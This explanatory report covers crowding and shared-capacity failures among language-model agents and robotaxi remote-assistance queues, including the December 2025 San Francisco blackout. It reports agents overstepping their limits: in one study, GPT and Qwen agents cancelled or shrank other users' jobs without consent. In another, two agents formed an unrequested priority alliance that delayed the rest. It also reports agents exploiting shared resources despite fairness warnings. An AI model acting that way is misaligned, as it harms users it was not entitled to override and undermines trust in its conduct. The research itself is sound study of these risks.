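Johnson compared five levels of sophistication:

| Level | Agents |
|---|---|
| 1 | Each uses the resource with probability C/N, independently of the others |
| 2 | Identical models with dispositions that adapt over time |
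| 3 | Different models that all follow their forecasts |
| 4 | Different models with adapting dispositions |
| 5 | As level 4, plus a rule that groups agents with similar dispositions |

Johnson calculated the results for levels 1 and 2 and simulated the others, with 20 random seeds of 500 rounds at each capacity. When capacity was scarce, level 1 overloaded the resource least often and level 2 most often. When there was room for more than about 60% of the agents, levels 4 and 5 hardly ever overloaded it. All five curves crossed near C/N = 0.5, where there is room for half the agents, and groups of 11 and 15 agents gave the same crossover. Johnson concludes that a designer who knows C/N can tell before deployment whether sophistication will help. For example, seven electric cars that share two charging stations should run identical, simple software, but with five stations they should have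 varied models that learn.

At C = 1, the level 5 agents overloaded the resource in 91.5% of rounds, yet the agents that followed their forecasts won 84.2% of rounds. An agent that uses the resource wins only if the resource isn't overloaded, so the followers can have won this way in at most 8.5% of rounds. They must have won at least three quarters of all rounds by staying away.

Johnson attributes the effect of grouping to the size of the blocs. A bloc of n agents that always act together adds n² to a measure of how widely demand varies. The level 5 agents usually split into blocs of 3, 3 and 1, which gives 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, while a single bloc of 7 gives 49. Smaller swings in demand should lead to fewer overloads when capacity is scarce. With 15 agents, grouping cut overload by 11.9 percentage points at C/N = 0.40 but raised it by 8.9 points at 0.67, where demand varied more than it needed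 to.

The variance argument is incomplete, because smaller swings reduce overload only if average demand is near or below capacity. If C = 2 and each bloc independently uses the resource half the time, a single bloc of 7 overloads it in 50% of rounds, while blocs of 3, 3 and 1 overload it in 75%, because either bloc of 3 is enough to exceed capacity. Something besides variance must have contributed to the improvement Johnson measured under scarcity.

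### Where the crossover comes from

In the level 1 baseline with C = 2, each of the seven agents enters with probability 2/7. The chance that no agent enters is (5/7)⁷, or 9.5%, the chance that exactly one enters is 26.6%, and the chance that exactly two enter is 31.9%. In the remaining 32% of rounds, three or more agents enter and overload the resource.

This baseline has an advantage because its designer builds both C and N into its agents, while agents at the other levels have neither number. The separate program uses C to turn a forecast into a choice, but this does not make demand match capacity. The dispositions at levels 4 and 5 start out evenly spread from 0 to 1, so for every agent that tends to follow its forecast, another tends equally strongly to go against it. If all the models made the same forecast, the average probability of entering would be 1/2 whatever the capacity, and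 average demand would be 3.5. Johnson reports that demand at level 5 did stay around 3 to 4 as capacity grew.

Two kinds of coin-flipping are enough to produce a similar crossover:

| Capacity | Overload if each agent enters with probability C/7 | Overload if each enters with probability 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

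The values in the two columns cross between C = 3 and C = 4, about half of N, although neither column involves a language model or any learning. Fair coins would overload a capacity of 1 slightly more often than Johnson's agents did. The crossover may therefore depend less on the agents' intelligence than on demand staying near half the population. Overload is low at high capacity, but some of that capacity goes unused. With room for six and an average demand of 3.5, two or three places typically stay empty.

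The experiment also does not show that agents form groups on their own, because Johnson's code determines when an agent leaves a group and which one it joins. Johnson lists spontaneous grouping as an open question. Johnson also argues that such small models are realistic for devices that must work offline. That is reasonable, but assistants that run on large models need separate tests.

### Larger models and coin-flipping

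Mori and Johnson ran a similar game with larger models in February 2026. Groups of three or four agents played for 30 to 100 rounds, and the agents knew both the number of agents (N) and the number of places (C). With four agents and two places, agents that flipped fair coins would overload the resource in 31% of rounds. The smaller models (GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) overloaded it in 53.8% of rounds, and the larger ones (GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) in 72.5%.

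The personality descriptions in the prompts had a much larger effect than the difference between large and small models. When three of the larger models competed for one place, they overloaded it 25% of the time if the prompt described every agent as cautious, 70% for contrarians, 81% for agents that believed in trends and 89% for optimists. Independent agents that each enter with probability 1/3 would overload the place 26% of the time. Mori and Johnson warn that the runs with large and small models may have differed in their mix of personalities and in how the software added randomness, so the comparison is weak evidence that more capable models share worse.

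Some overload is also reasonable given the agents' prompt, which asked them to win as many rounds as possible. With three agents and one place, the expected number of winners per round is 3p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2, where half of all rounds end in overload. This does not justify the agents' behavior in the four-player game, where p = 1/2 also produces the most winners.

Even when overload is low, some agents can go unserved for long stretches. Mori and Johnson grouped the agents by behaviour, and in the group that held back most, the longest stretch without being served averaged 73.5 rounds. Three of those agents got nothing in 100 rounds.

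In a later experiment, Chong, Khor and Ismady (*Crowded at the Frontier*, November 2026) separated a model's capability from the number of agents using it. They mixed agents running a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with agents running a weaker one, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, in groups of 11 that played the minority game, where the less crowded side wins.

Suppose each weaker agent picks the popular side with probability 1/2 + ε, and each stronger agent picks the other side with probability s. The two pulls cancel when the stronger agents make up a share

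f* = 2ε / (2ε + 2s − 1)

of the group. With ε = 0.1 and s = 0.8, f* is 0.25. Beyond that share, the stronger agents turn the quiet side into the crowded one.

In the experiment, a single stronger agent had a small and uncertain advantage. Two or three had none, and six did worse than the weaker agents. The advantage disappeared when stronger agents made up a share of about 0.13 of the group, close to the 0.14 that the formula predicted, though with so few agents the prediction could have been anywhere from 0.07 to 0.25. The losses also appeared in a control where the stronger agents shared a rule that took no account of the other agents, so acting alike was enough to cause them, whether or not the stronger model predicted what the others would do.

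### Copies that read the same message

A broadcast can make copies of a model act alike even when the advice in it is good. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, September 2026), 50 agents running on GPT-5.4 mini chose between two identical roads every day. The journey took 20 + 80n/50 minutes on a road with n agents, so an even split gave everyone 60 minutes. Each agent had its own recent travel times, and the researchers varied what other information it received.

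| Daily broadcast | Typical average journey |
|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 minutes |
| A tip naming the road that was less crowded | 64 minutes |
| The tip, plus a warning that many drivers may follow it | 95 minutes |

Without the broadcast warning, nearly all the agents switched roads every day, so the congestion moved too. With the warning, about 96% settled on one road and stayed there because they expected the other to fill up. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, the trip took 95 minutes on the crowded road. An agent that moved to the other road alone would have needed only 26 minutes, so this was not an equilibrium. Yet the pattern lasted for all 100 rounds of the longest runs.

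Unlike the agents, human groups of 20 stayed close to an even split after reading the same tip and warning. In mixed groups of 15 agents and five people, the people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. The people's journeys averaged 44 minutes, compared with 80 for the agents.

The same researchers then tested agents that had good reason to use the information they received. In Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari's *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (November 2026), agents submitted jobs to two servers before a deadline. Server A had recovered from a failure, but the outdated official status report still listed it as down. With one round left, nine jobs remained, of which server A could complete six and server B two. The researchers showed every agent a record proving that A had just completed a job.

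If m agents choose A and b choose B, the servers complete

min(m, 6) + min(b, 2)

jobs. Seven requests to A and two to B would complete eight. Agents that choose independently cannot count on that split, but if each picks A with probability 0.74, they complete 7.40 jobs on average.

GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent almost every valid request to A, which left B idle, and completed about six jobs. Each agent had a two in three chance of being served at A, but any one that switched to B would certainly have been served. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite made the opposite mistake, sending 147 of 216 requests to B, the smaller server, and completing 4.88 jobs on average. Telling Luna and Haiku that nine agents remained did not solve the problem.

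Crowding does not always waste capacity. In variants with only six jobs left, or with a second round to finish them, Luna and Haiku lost nothing by sending every job to A.

### Shared stocks that run down

In these games, an overload mostly affects the current round. Heavy use of a battery or another resource that replenishes over time also reduces what is available later.

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied such a stock in groups of up to 256 agents. Asking a language model for every move would have been expensive, so they had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini describe strategies and then write them as programs. Half the prompts asked for a selfish strategy and half for one that served the group. A developer can inspect each program before the game, and the program can respond to what happens during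 it, but the model cannot change the strategy once play begins.

In each round, an agent takes either a small share of the stock or twice as much. If every agent takes the small share, half the stock remains and grows back in full, but if every agent takes the double share, the stock is used up and never recovers. Under the game's growth rule, the stock can last only if more than two thirds of the agents take the small share.

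Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users with higher payoffs. In groups of four, 56% of users ended up with group-minded prompts, and the groups scored 91% on a scale from the worst possible total payoff (0%) to the best (100%). In groups of 64, the figures were only 19% and 15%. Small groups probably do better because some of them consist entirely of restrained agents, which earn more and attract imitators. Even when all 64 agents in a group had group-minded strategies written by Gemini, they scored only about 50%.

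Agents that decide afresh each round can also exhaust a stock. In July 2026, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, in *Draining the Energy Commons*, gave four copies of one model a shared energy reserve of 60 kilowatt-hours (kWh), half full at the start. Each agent's task was to keep its own electricity supply going. The reserve renewed itself by

rS(1 − S/K)

each round, where S is the energy stored, K is the capacity and r is the renewal rate. Renewal is highest when the reserve is half full, at rK/4.

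Together the agents needed 11 kWh from the reserve each round. GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all kept it in good condition when peak renewal was 13.75 or 11 kWh. When the researchers cut the peak to 9.17 kWh, the reserve ran out within 24 rounds in 29 of 30 runs. At first, the agents could have avoided this by saving about 1.8 kWh per round, which is less than 0.5 kWh of each agent's nightly demand of 10 kWh. They could have switched off flexible demand or contributed spare daytime energy, but their requests in the first 12 rounds averaged 1.21 times peak renewal. Nearly all the resulting shortage came in the last 12 rounds and fell on the same four agents.

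Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that even purely self-interested agents would preserve the reserve if they gave enough weight to later rounds, so self-interest alone does not explain the models' behaviour. The models behaved like impatient agents, but poor planning or a misunderstanding of how the reserve renews could produce the same pattern.

### Bids and paid priority

Charging for capacity can restrain demand, but language models may respond to the rules in unexpected ways. In April 2026, Yao and colleagues used agents running on Gemini Pro to test Kelly's mechanism, in which agents pay their bids and receive capacity in proportion to them. When prompted to consider only the current round, the agents made bids that settled at the equilibrium. In a longer prompt, the researchers told the agents that they would all gain by cutting their bids together, and advised them to start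 with low bids, match others' low bids and punish high ones.

In one run with the longer prompt, an agent that valued the whole capacity at 2 began in a stalemate, gaining 0.50 per round. Later it bid 0.1 against its opponent's 0.2 and gained 0.57, despite receiving only a third of the capacity. It kept its bid low to encourage its opponent to match it. This is weak evidence of spontaneous cooperation, because the prompt supplied most of the strategy. The cooperation also broke down when several agents could see only the sum of all bids, and they behaved erratically. They had all the information they needed, because each agent's payoff depends on the others' bids only through that sum. Many real services also reveal only their total load.

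Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, had agents compete for a limited supply of cheap time on the chips that run AI models. An agent could pay a fee to secure its place in the queue. In some runs, two agents repeatedly gave each other priority and delayed the rest, although nobody had told them to form an alliance. Paid priority can push the other agents into slower or unaffordable service and leave some of their jobs unfinished.

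### One agent per user or one agent for everyone

A single agent that handles everyone's requests can avoid much of this competition. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, October 2026) compared such a coordinator with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The experiments used two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), two versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol and Terra) and Qwen3.8 Max, though not every model in every setting. The table shows how close the two Claude models came to the best possible result when team members could message each other.

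| Shared capacity | Separate agents: Opus 5, Sonnet 5 | One coordinator: Opus 5, Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| An overnight budget of language-model use for 4 to 16 researchers | 30%, 12% | 64%, 32% |
| One or two machines that test four programmers' code before a release | 81%, 78% | 92%, 93% |
| A fully booked clinic that must fit in urgent patients, with facts spread over several calls | 70%, 45% | 85%, 60% |

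In a fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips for users, one of whom had a special request. The coordinator honoured that request about twice as often as the teams did.

The research budget most resembles the capacity games. In one case, four users had 92 jobs that needed almost three times the budget, so someone had to decide which jobs mattered most. Larger teams were less likely to set these priorities. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Lower scores in larger teams were also associated with late starts and spending on jobs that never finished. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5 agents rarely did so, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a run can score well overall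 even when agents treat some users unfairly.

The coordinator saw every request and made every decision, and the clinic results partly show which advantage mattered more. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, the GPT-5.6 Sol team succeeded 93% of the time and its coordinator 97%. When the facts were scattered, the team's success rate fell to 57% and the coordinator's only to 93%. Missing information therefore explains most of the gap for that model, but less of it for Opus 5. In 80% of the cases with scattered facts where the Opus 5 team failed a patient, at least one agent eventually had all the facts about how urgent the case was, but the team still did not book the patient in time.

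The personal assistants had trouble with timing. In at least 94% of completed team runs, the special request had been sent to the agent that placed the order, but that agent could see the request when ordering only 47 to 67% of the time. Part of the disadvantage of using separate agents therefore comes from poor message handling and has little to do with scarce capacity.

### Why the results conflict

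Feedback has helped agents in some experiments and hurt them in others, depending on what they need to learn from it. In a version of the server experiment without a failure, Ezaki and colleagues showed GPT-6 Luna agents how many requests each server had received. All 16 agents chose server A, which rejected ten of them. Those ten then chose B, and the eight still waiting after that returned to A. The jobs finished sooner without the counts. But when A had failed and recovered, Claude Haiku 5.5 agents could see from the same kind of count that a request to A had succeeded. They missed 20% of deadlines with the counts and 74% without them.

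The road experiment shows why the same numbers can have opposite effects. When Ezaki and colleagues added yesterday's travel times to the tip alone, the average journey rose from 64 to 80 minutes. When they added the times to the tip and warning together, it fell from 95 to 86. In both cases, the times led more agents to take the less crowded road. With the tip alone, about half the agents were already taking that road, so the extra agents overcrowded it. With the tip and warning, hardly any were taking it, so the shift shortened the average journey.

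Messages between agents also had mixed effects in Paliskara and colleagues' tests. In the research budget test, teams without messages achieved only 7% of the best result with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. In the clinic test, Opus 5 teams had a higher success rate without messages (81%) than with them (70%) in the runs that both completed. Clinic agents could already see shared notes and a calendar, so they depended less on messages.

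More reasoning does not reliably improve results. At the scarcest setting of the energy experiment, greater reasoning effort cut Gemini's average shortfall relative to the best reserve level from 46% to 10%, but it did not significantly change the results for GPT or Grok. A model can also reason well about its own prospects and still make the same choice as every other copy, as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did when they reasoned before choosing but still crowded onto one server.

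### Remedies the researchers tested

| Remedy | Setting and model | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different random number for each agent | Servers, GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 jobs | 7.38 jobs |
| The same | Servers, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.88 jobs | 7.42 jobs |
| A warning to only 5 of 20 agents instead of all | Roads, GPT-5.4 mini | 95 minutes | 65 minutes |
| A lead, a known order of priority and an instruction to drop the last item | Code tests, Opus 5 | 81% | 97% |
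| Stricter booking instructions | Clinic, Opus 5 | 71% | 95% |
| No order until the agent has read its messages | Reruns of failed group bookings, Opus 5 | 46% | 73% |

The agents got no instructions for using the random numbers, but Sol and Gemini used them in a way that spread requests over both servers. The numbers helped only because they differed between agents. When all nine Sol agents saw the same number, they completed 5.12 jobs, fewer than with no number. Luna and Haiku mostly ignored the numbers. In Chong and colleagues' game, private numbers also did not restore the stronger model's advantage, because few of its choices followed them.

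An explicit rule can work where a number alone does not, but it has to cover every agent. One rule assigned agents with numbers below 0.22 to server B and let the rest choose. It raised Haiku's result from 6.00 to 7.33 jobs but lowered Luna's from 6.25 to 5.25, because too many of Luna's unassigned agents also chose B. When the rule also assigned the remaining agents to A, Sol and Haiku followed it exactly and completed 7.46 jobs. They still fell short of eight because the number of agents with low numbers varied from group to group.

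Instructions worked well in the clinic, but Huang and colleagues found that warnings and appeals to fairness often failed to stop agents from exploiting shared resources. This may be because a clinic agent that books its urgent patient sooner also serves its own user, whereas an agent that gives up paid priority loses by it. Huang and colleagues suggest that such cases need rules built into the system, like audits or limits that agents cannot ignore.

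Whether a lead helps also depends on the task. In the research budget task, adding a lead improved Claude teams of every size, and leads told to rank jobs by value did better than the coordinator in teams of four and eight. In the group booking task, letting only a lead place the order achieved almost nothing, because the lead could still act before reading its messages. Programmers in one company can appoint a lead or agree on an order of priority, but strangers whose assistants use the same service usually have nobody with that authority unless the service's operator takes on the role.

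## Case reports from robotaxi fleets

A driverless car that is unsure how to proceed can ask a remote human assistant for help, and many cars share a few assistants. *Advice, not control* (Waymo, 2026) describes how this works at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. The assistants answer the car's questions, and its software can accept or reject each answer. They do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars.

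If each assistant helps one car at a time, the capacity-to-population ratio (C/N) is about 0.02. That is enough as long as cars need help rarely and at different times. Suppose each answer takes half a minute, so 70 assistants can answer 140 questions a minute, and the fleet asks 100 a minute on average. If the cars ask independently, the number of questions in any one minute will nearly always be between 70 and 130, and few cars will wait long. The questions are no longer independent if a single event makes hundreds of cars ask at once.

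### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) described the effect on its fleet in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. A Waymo car treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes requests confirmation from a remote assistant before going and waits for the answer.

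*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account. SFMTA filed it two weeks later for itself and the police, fire and emergency departments. The table combines the two timelines.

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | First traffic lights go dark | Waymo |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation that caused the outage and find a Waymo car blocking traffic | City |
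| About 3 pm | Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because its own facilities are losing power | Waymo |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation begin to far exceed the normal volume | Waymo |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, and a disabled Waymo car stops it on the way | City |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service | Waymo |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives most of its reports about driverless cars | City |

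Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, about two per car. After over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, so Waymo or someone else had to retrieve a car after at most 63 of them.

A car that drove on by itself may still have had help, because California counts a stop only if the car cannot proceed without outside assistance, which includes an answer from a remote assistant. But Waymo warned that some of the stops were unrelated to dark signals. Some cars may have been stuck in traffic or waiting behind another stationary vehicle, and it is not always possible to tell whether a car needed help without an expert review of each stop.

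Within days, Waymo had reported in its first account, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Even if all 1,593 stops had happened at dark signals, there would have been fewer than one stop for every four crossings.

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) wrote in its summary of a public hearing that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. That figure probably counts stops rather than individual cars, since Waymo had only about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

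### The city's record

SFMTA identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the reports mentioned several driverless cars, and a fifth mentioned emergency services. In seven incidents, Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

The ambulance was on its way to an address near Natoma and 7th Streets. Staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5:28 pm to have the car moved, and called again at 5:55 to ask when a field team would arrive. The ambulance was 40 minutes late. SFMTA does not say whether the delay harmed anyone.

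The hotline was a second queue for human help. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the calls, an average of five minutes each. One call took 53 minutes, most of it on hold. According to SFCTA, Waymo told the city's supervisors in March 2026 that the surge in requests from its cars had also slowed its answers to the hotline. That may be true, but calls took even longer on average during an emergency in June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls.

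The surge also cannot easily explain the car that blocked firefighters at 2:20 pm, more than two and a half hours before Waymo noticed unusual demand. Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble in the first hours of the outage. But the city's emergency director, Mary Ellen Carroll, told the supervisors that problems with driverless cars had begun "almost immediately", The Voice SF reported.

The city's count also has weaknesses. City staff keep records to run emergency services, not to evaluate robotaxis, and SFMTA believes that busy staff missed many incidents. Even so, the city documented at least four incidents in which first responders moved a driverless car, whereas Waymo knew of two. A blackout also makes people more likely to call. Calls to 911 rose by about 40% that day, much less than the sevenfold rise in reports about driverless cars, but most reports about the cars came through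 311, the city's non-emergency number. SFMTA also acknowledges that the effects of the outage are difficult to separate from those of the stranded cars.

### How a cautious rule fills a queue

When a car asks for confirmation at a junction where the traffic lights are out, it loses a few seconds and may avoid a crash. Waymo says it adopted this rule out of caution during its early deployment, and that the rule worked well in smaller outages. But each request takes up a human assistant's time, and when hundreds of cars follow the rule in the same hour, requests can arrive faster than people can answer them.

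Demand only slightly above capacity can cause long waits. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 assistants handle the cars in one city and each answer takes half a minute, so they clear 40 requests a minute. During a blackout, 44 requests arrive each minute, 10% more than the assistants can handle. The queue grows by four a minute and reaches 220 cars after 55 minutes. If the assistants answer in order, a new request then takes 220/40 = 5.5 minutes to reach the front. With half as many cars, 22 requests would arrive each minute and hardly any cars would wait.

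Each request in this queue creates an externality because it takes 1.5 seconds of the team's capacity and delays every later request by that long until the queue is empty. If a car makes an unnecessary request in the first minute, about 2,400 more requests follow over the next 54 minutes. The unnecessary request adds about an hour to other cars' total waiting time, although the car that made it hardly waits at all.

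The example probably exaggerates what happened in San Francisco. After 20 minutes, every new request waits more than two minutes, so the last 35 minutes would produce 1,540 stops long enough to count under California's definition. Waymo logged 1,593 such stops from all causes in eleven hours. The example also keeps demand constant, although a waiting car sends no further requests. If there were 829 cars on the road, and each sent requests at the same rate whenever it was moving, the queue would level off at about 75 and the delay at just under two minutes. Longer delays would require a larger surge, or waiting cars that block others, which then need help too.

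Connection speed makes almost no difference to such delays. Waymo reports a median one-way network delay of 0.15 seconds for assistants in the United States and 0.25 seconds for those abroad, both less than a thousandth of a 5.5-minute wait.

Where a car waits matters much more. If all 220 cars in the example were waiting at the kerb, the delay would mostly affect their own passengers, but cars waiting at a junction also hold up buses, ambulances and each other.

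### Rival explanations

Before Waymo gave its account, Axios had pointed to another possible explanation, noting that the outage had disrupted mobile networks and that robotaxis risked losing contact with their remote staff. If that happened, the cars might have stopped even with an assistant free for each of them.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith offered several possible explanations, labelled as speculation. Communications might have failed, or the cars might have rejected everything the assistants suggested. The company might also have lacked a good system for sorting and assigning requests when there were more than its staff could handle, which could cause longer delays than the staff shortage itself. Smith also noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. If three are stuck in a line, answering the last one first does not help, because it still cannot move.

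Waymo then reported a "concentrated spike" in requests and a backlog. Its timeline supports this, because the same cars and staff apparently coped with dark signals for several hours when there were fewer requests. The power cut was a shared cause, but the slow answers look like congestion. This is the best-documented case of congestion among the robotaxi stoppages described here, though the key evidence comes from the company. Waymo has not published figures for requests per minute, so outsiders cannot check how far demand exceeded capacity or whether some cars had also lost their connection.

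### Waymo's fixes

Waymo told the commission that it had made two changes by the end of January 2026. An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly rise. Waymo can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context so they make fewer requests.

In the invented example, cutting requests by a tenth at the start would lower them to 39.6 a minute, just below capacity, and prevent a lasting queue. The same cut after 55 minutes would shrink the queue by only 0.4 requests a minute, so the 220 waiting cars would take more than nine hours to clear. An early alert could therefore help more than a much larger response an hour later.

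Waymo also told the supervisors about better training for its hotline staff and a triage system for deciding which problems to handle first, according to SFCTA. Triage could put a car blocking an ambulance ahead of one waiting at an empty junction, though it adds no capacity. The city wants regulators to go further and require emergency plans that companies test with local agencies.

Fewer confirmations also mean fewer chances for a person to catch a mistake, although people make mistakes too. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Pressing assistants to answer faster might make such errors more common.

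Nothing published since January shows how these fixes perform in a blackout of similar size. The two later stoppages below had different triggers.

On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck after a fireworks display at the Golden Gate Bridge. Some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Waymo blamed extreme traffic congestion, and many people nearby reported losing mobile phone service. Giving an informed opinion about what could go wrong rather than a finding about that night, the engineer Phil Koopman told the station that cars without a connection could not get help, and that Waymo had too few assistants to free 100 cars at once.

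Others blamed Waymo itself. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie told the state in a letter that stuck driverless cars had blocked key streets. Uber had made a similar complaint two days earlier, but it competes for the same passengers. The traffic, the phone network and a shortage of assistants could each have kept the cars in place, and the published accounts do not separate their effects. Marking a blackout region would not have helped with any of these problems.

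Waymo acted earlier when a storm flooded streets on 18 November 2026. The company said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before pausing service at about 11 am, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Several cars still got stuck and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Reducing the fleet was a sensible precaution against a queue because it limits how many cars can request help at once. But a flooded street can stop a car however quickly an assistant answers, and the reports do not show whether requests ever exceeded capacity.

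### Cruise in San Francisco, August 2023

Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, changed its explanation of an earlier stoppage. In August 2023, about ten of its cars stopped in San Francisco and blocked traffic. Cruise first blamed a large festival, which it said had strained wireless bandwidth and delayed its contact with the cars. It later blamed a pedestrian and said that limited bandwidth had slowed remote help.

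Cruise first said that network congestion started the stoppage, but later said that congestion only prolonged it. More bandwidth would have prevented the stoppage if the first account is right, but only shortened it if the later one is. To decide between them, an investigator would need to know when each car stopped, when it asked for help and how good its connection was at that time.

Cruise's shortage also had a different cause from Waymo's. Ten cars add very little to the network load from a festival crowd's phones, so a smaller Cruise fleet would have had much the same trouble connecting. Waymo's cars created most of the demand for Waymo's assistants, so a smaller fleet would have shortened the queue.

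### Apollo Go in Wuhan, March 2026

Cars in a fleet can also stop together without any sign of excess demand. On the evening of 31 March 2026, cars run by Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. The failure reportedly affected at least 100 cars, according to the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu. According to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026), police began receiving reports at 8:57 pm and later said that nobody was injured and that they suspected a system failure.

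*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, gives a more specific explanation. It says the cars lost their connection to Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a rule that made them stop where they were. That would resemble the failed map server described at the start, which stops every car no matter how few are on the road. But the commentary names no official source, and an overloaded platform could also drop its connections.

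Wuhan's transport officials said on 2 April that they would publish the results of their investigation. Five months later, the company's cars were running again in some outer districts, but it had still not disclosed what triggered the failure, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). A suspected system failure is the only official explanation in these reports, so there is no good basis for calling the stoppage a case of congestion.

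Passengers' accounts of getting help afterwards also conflict. One passenger quoted by FintecDaily pressed the emergency button and reached customer service in about 10 to 20 seconds. Another had to call more than 20 times, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). Customer service may have been overloaded after the cars stopped, but that would not explain why they stopped.

China has since drafted a mandatory safety standard that could help with both kinds of failure. According to the commentary, it would require a car to use its own systems to handle an unstable connection or a failure of remote assistance. A car that can leave a junction unaided does not block traffic there while it waits for help, whether the cloud is down or 200 other cars are ahead of it in the queue.

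### Undisclosed figures

To calculate the load on remote assistants, an outsider needs to know how often cars ask for help and how long the answers take. Markey's office asked seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, how often their remote staff intervene, and all seven refused to say. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from Waymo's figure of 70 assistants for 3,000 cars whether the assistants are normally idle half the time or nearly fully occupied, which determines how large a surge they could absorb.

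The number of stops in San Francisco became public only because Waymo chose to release it. The company first claimed that the data were confidential, then disclosed the total while reserving the right to withhold similar data in future. The total counts every stop equally, regardless of how long it lasted. At the March hearing, Waymo declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have more capacity to respond, according to SFCTA.

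The dispatch records show that a stationary robotaxi delayed an ambulance, but case reports are much weaker evidence of how often such incidents happen. Small outages in which every car gets a prompt answer lead to no hearings and get little press coverage. Barmann reports that after the July stoppage, Waymo pointed out that it had operated successfully during World Cup games and the Super Bowl. Any estimate of the failure rate should include those events, but without data on requests and delays, nobody outside the company can tell how close its staff came to being overloaded.

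Waymo's logs might show how much of the December disruption the queue caused, if they record when each stopped car requested help, when it got an answer and how many other requests were waiting. If a car moved off seconds after a late answer, the queue probably caused most of its delay. If it stopped before any backlog formed, as the car outside the burning substation may have done, something else was the cause.

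## Records from aircraft, markets and web services

Waymo's request logs are private, but regulators, researchers and site operators have published records of other automated systems that share a channel. These systems have crowded one another for years, and some of the records include both the load and the delay or outage that came with it. Many of the systems are much simpler than AI agents:

| System | What it does | Is it an AI agent? |
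|---|---|---|
| Aircraft transmitter | Broadcasts the aircraft's position on a schedule | No, it decides nothing |
| Trading program | Reads prices, then places and cancels orders | It acts without human input, but often by fixed rules |
| Web crawler | Follows links and copies pages | Usually not, even when the pages will train an AI model |
| Coding agent | Plans and carries out programming work by calling a language model many times | Yes |

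A channel fills up in the same way whatever is sending the messages. The type of sender matters more when choosing a remedy, because the owner of a trading program or crawler may look for a way around a new rule, which an aircraft transmitter will not do.

### Aircraft on 1090 MHz

In busy airspace, most aircraft determine their position by satellite and broadcast it to air traffic control and each other. The transmitting half of this system is called ADS-B Out. CFI Notebook's *Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast* gives two US frequencies for it, 978 and 1090 MHz, and a rate of about one broadcast a second. On 1090 MHz, aircraft send position and velocity in separate messages, each lasting 120 microseconds and sent about twice a second.

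The aircraft transmit at random, without listening first and without the shared time slots of slotted ALOHA. A message overlaps with any other that starts within 120 microseconds of it, before or after, so the window for overlap is 240 microseconds. If N other transmitters are in range and each sends four messages a second at random moments, a message avoids overlap with probability e^(−0.00096N).

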